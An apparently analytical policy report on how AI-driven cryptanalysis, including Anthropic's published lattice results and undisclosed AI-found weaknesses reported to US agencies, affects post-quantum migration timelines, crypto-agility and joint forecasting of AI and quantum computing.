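HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is very hard in so many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, also use lattices, specifically "structured" ones, whose repeating patterns make the methods more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit.

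On 30 November, Anthropic published several results on lattices that an unreleased Claude model had found. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown them to outside cryptographers, who assessed them in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result, a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, shows that enlarging the lattices in one particular way would add much less security than experts had believed.

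As a simplified example of the difference, if breaking a lattice of size $n$ took $2^n$ operations, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the number of operations from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. If it took $n^{\log_2 n}$ operations, the same change would raise the number only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$.

The real attack would take far more computation than these formulas show. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of NIST's two standards, so the attack is much less efficient than the ones cryptographers already knew. The standards also keep $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the slower growth doesn't apply to them directly. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

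The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten a real system. It also mentions a separate advance, in which researchers used a mathematical result from OpenAI to find slightly better attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

Cryptographers disagree about how the findings should affect confidence. Anthropic said its findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that they should if anything raise confidence in the standards, because AI laboratories have evidently been attacking them and this was the best they found. That argument is fair for the next few years, but it depends on the laboratories publishing what they find, and they have since become more secretive.

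### The undisclosed discoveries

A second warning followed on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to PQC. It suggested that systems that can't yet switch might use larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

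Because this came two days after Anthropic's papers, many people assumed the two were connected. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 December that they were not. Whitehouse called the undisclosed discovery new and valid, and said it concerns other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

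In a joint statement two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the distinction (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

| | Published lattice results | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them? | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
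| What do they affect? | Structured lattices, so far only in theory | Some methods in use today, which officials haven't named |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes, an impossibly large one | Officials won't say |
| Can outside experts check them? | Yes | No |

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk systems. It also asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is improving so fast.

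Britain left its timetable unchanged, although Whitehouse said nobody should treat the dates as optional. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They know what the weaknesses are, so their haste is some evidence that the threat is urgent, although young software companies can also change their systems more easily than a government can.

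### The request to pause research

The government received private warnings months before the public one. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies had been telling the government about their progress since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause it.

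*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused such work. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and let the agency see significant findings first. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company paused. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the agency has disputed the claim that it asked for a pause.

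A pause would give agencies more time to replace vulnerable methods before anyone learns how to break them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research. But a pause in American laboratories doesn't stop research abroad. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up almost two thirds of the lead.

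The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) calls for the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. Without such briefings, an agency that isn't told the secret has to decide how urgently to act without knowing which of its systems are at risk.

The case for secrecy is strongest for attacks on methods that millions of people still use, and much weaker for research on the replacements. Agencies are about to spend billions of dollars installing lattice methods, so it is far better to find any serious flaw in them now.

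### Leaving the old methods for less certain ones

AI may break today's encryption before a quantum computer does, which is a reason to migrate faster. But AI may also weaken the lattice methods that agencies are migrating to, which is a reason for caution.

The first effect changes Mosca's inequality. Its $z$ was the number of years until a CRQC exists, but it should be the number of years until anyone can break the encryption by any method. The lower figure in Mosca and Piani's latest survey gives a 28 percent chance of a CRQC within ten years. If there is also an independent 10 percent chance that AI finds a practical attack for ordinary computers, a figure that is purely an assumption, the total chance is

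$$1 - (0.72 \times 0.90) = 0.352$$

or about 35 percent. Applied to a method that a CRQC can't break, the same reasoning would make AI the main danger.

Doubts about lattices do not justify keeping the old methods. Google's larger attack on elliptic curves needs about 90 million of the most resource-intensive quantum operations, or roughly $2^{26}$, while Anthropic's attack on the new standards would need more than $2^{1000}$. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore recommends continuing the migration.

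The choice is harder for equipment that nobody can update later. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method based on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. It doesn't depend on lattices, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, more than twice the size of the common lattice signature described earlier. That size is probably manageable for a satellite that checks a signature only when it installs new firmware, but it would be a much greater burden for a busy website, which sends signatures with every new connection.

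NIST's first post-quantum standard for key establishment was a lattice method. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup. The Cryptography Incident Review Group calls for NIST to standardise more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

### Crypto-agility

Crypto-agility lets a government migrate to post-quantum cryptography now without depending entirely on it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats agility as part of that migration, on the grounds that cryptography is changing faster than people are used to. Crypto-agility has three main parts.

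The first is an inventory. When a method fails, an agency has to know which systems use it, who maintains them and which suppliers can change them. GAO's audit suggests that most US agencies couldn't yet answer those questions.

The second is replaceable components. Programmers often write a particular cryptographic method into an application, so changing the method means rewriting and retesting the application. In an agile system, the application calls a separate cryptographic library to create a signature without specifying the method, which administrators choose in the library's settings. Administrators also need to rehearse the change, because larger keys or signatures can break software designed for smaller ones.

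The third is more than one family of methods. An agency that can switch only from one structured-lattice method to another gains little if someone breaks structured lattices in general. Hybrids help because an attacker has to break both halves. But in a hybrid of an elliptic curve and a lattice method, only the lattice half would still protect data once a CRQC existed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and combining two post-quantum families would avoid this problem. Hybrids are still complex and use more resources, as OMB complains, but they now protect against a more plausible danger.

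Agility costs money at the start and pays off only if the agency has to switch again. Suppose, with invented figures, that it adds $2 million to the cost of a system and cuts the cost of a later replacement from $10 million to $1 million. Spending $2 million to save $9 million is worthwhile if the chance of needing the replacement is above about 22 percent. This calculation leaves out the value of switching quickly, which may matter more than the money. Agility is very likely worth its cost in a tax system that will run for 20 years, but it may not be in a laptop that the agency will discard in three.

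It also has limits. It can't protect data an adversary has already copied, and every extra method adds code that can contain mistakes and may leave room for a downgrade attack. Some equipment also has its protections built in for life (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

Web traffic is the easiest case. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* notes that web connections use temporary keys and short-lived certificates, and that the computers at each end already negotiate which cryptographic method to use. Code signing and private networks often depend on keys that last for years. Success on the web is therefore weak evidence of how fast a power company could change its equipment.

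Smaller organisations may struggle most. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, who expects infrastructure operators and others short of money and staff to have the greatest difficulty. Keyfactor sells products for this work, but GAO's findings at much richer organisations support his view.

### Forecasting two technologies together

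Most forecasts cover one technology at a time. Forecasters survey physicists about quantum computers and computer scientists about AI, so they might not ask either group how progress in one field would affect the other.

AI has already helped with quantum algorithms, as Anthropic's lattice result shows. There is less evidence that it can help with hardware. In 2024, researchers at Google published AlphaQubit, a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. On data from Google's Sycamore chip, it made 30 percent fewer mistakes than a leading fast method. That version was too slow to correct a superconducting machine during a calculation, but it showed that AI can improve a component that a CRQC needs.

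Larger effects are still hypothetical. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* assumes that AI will help engineers correct errors, calibrate machines and find better codes. Across its scenarios, the risk to RSA passes 50 percent between 2029 and 2032. All of its authors have ties to EnQuanta, which sells crypto-agile products, and the dates follow from assumptions they chose, so the paper is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast.

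The earlier two-curve calculation can serve as another example. If AI doubled the pace of both trends from now on, the curves would cross in 2034 instead of 2042. With the same five-year delay, the machine would work in 2039 instead of 2047. No one has shown that AI can speed up both trends this much, particularly for hardware, where engineers still have to build and cool each machine.

A link between two technologies also changes the chance that both arrive together. Suppose the chance of a CRQC by the end of 2036 is 30 percent, and the chance of AI that can do most scientific research by then is 40 percent. Suppose also that, if such AI arrives, the chance of a CRQC rises to 50 percent. The chance of getting both is then

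$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{if unrelated:}\quad & 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.12\\
\text{if linked:}\quad & 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.20
\end{aligned}
$$

The forecast for each emergency is the same in both lines, but the link raises the chance of both happening by two thirds and the chance of neither happening from 42 to 50 percent. A government that plans to use the same security engineers and reserve funds for whichever emergency comes first needs to know about the link, because the link makes it more likely that both emergencies will require them.

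The same applies to hybrids. If two methods have a 10 percent and a 5 percent chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.5 percent. If the same AI progress threatens both, so that a break of the first raises the second's chance of failing to 30 percent, the chance that both fail is 3 percent. The hybrid is still safer than either method alone, but it is six times as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were unrelated.

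A planner can't model every link between technologies, and most pairs probably have little effect on each other. AI deserves special attention because it can speed up research in many fields at once. A government could begin by asking its quantum experts for two forecasts of when a quantum breakthrough will come, one assuming AI automates most research by 2030 and one assuming it doesn't. If the dates differ by only a year, the government can keep planning for the two technologies separately. If they differ by ten, the office that sets encryption deadlines should follow AI research as closely as it follows quantum hardware.
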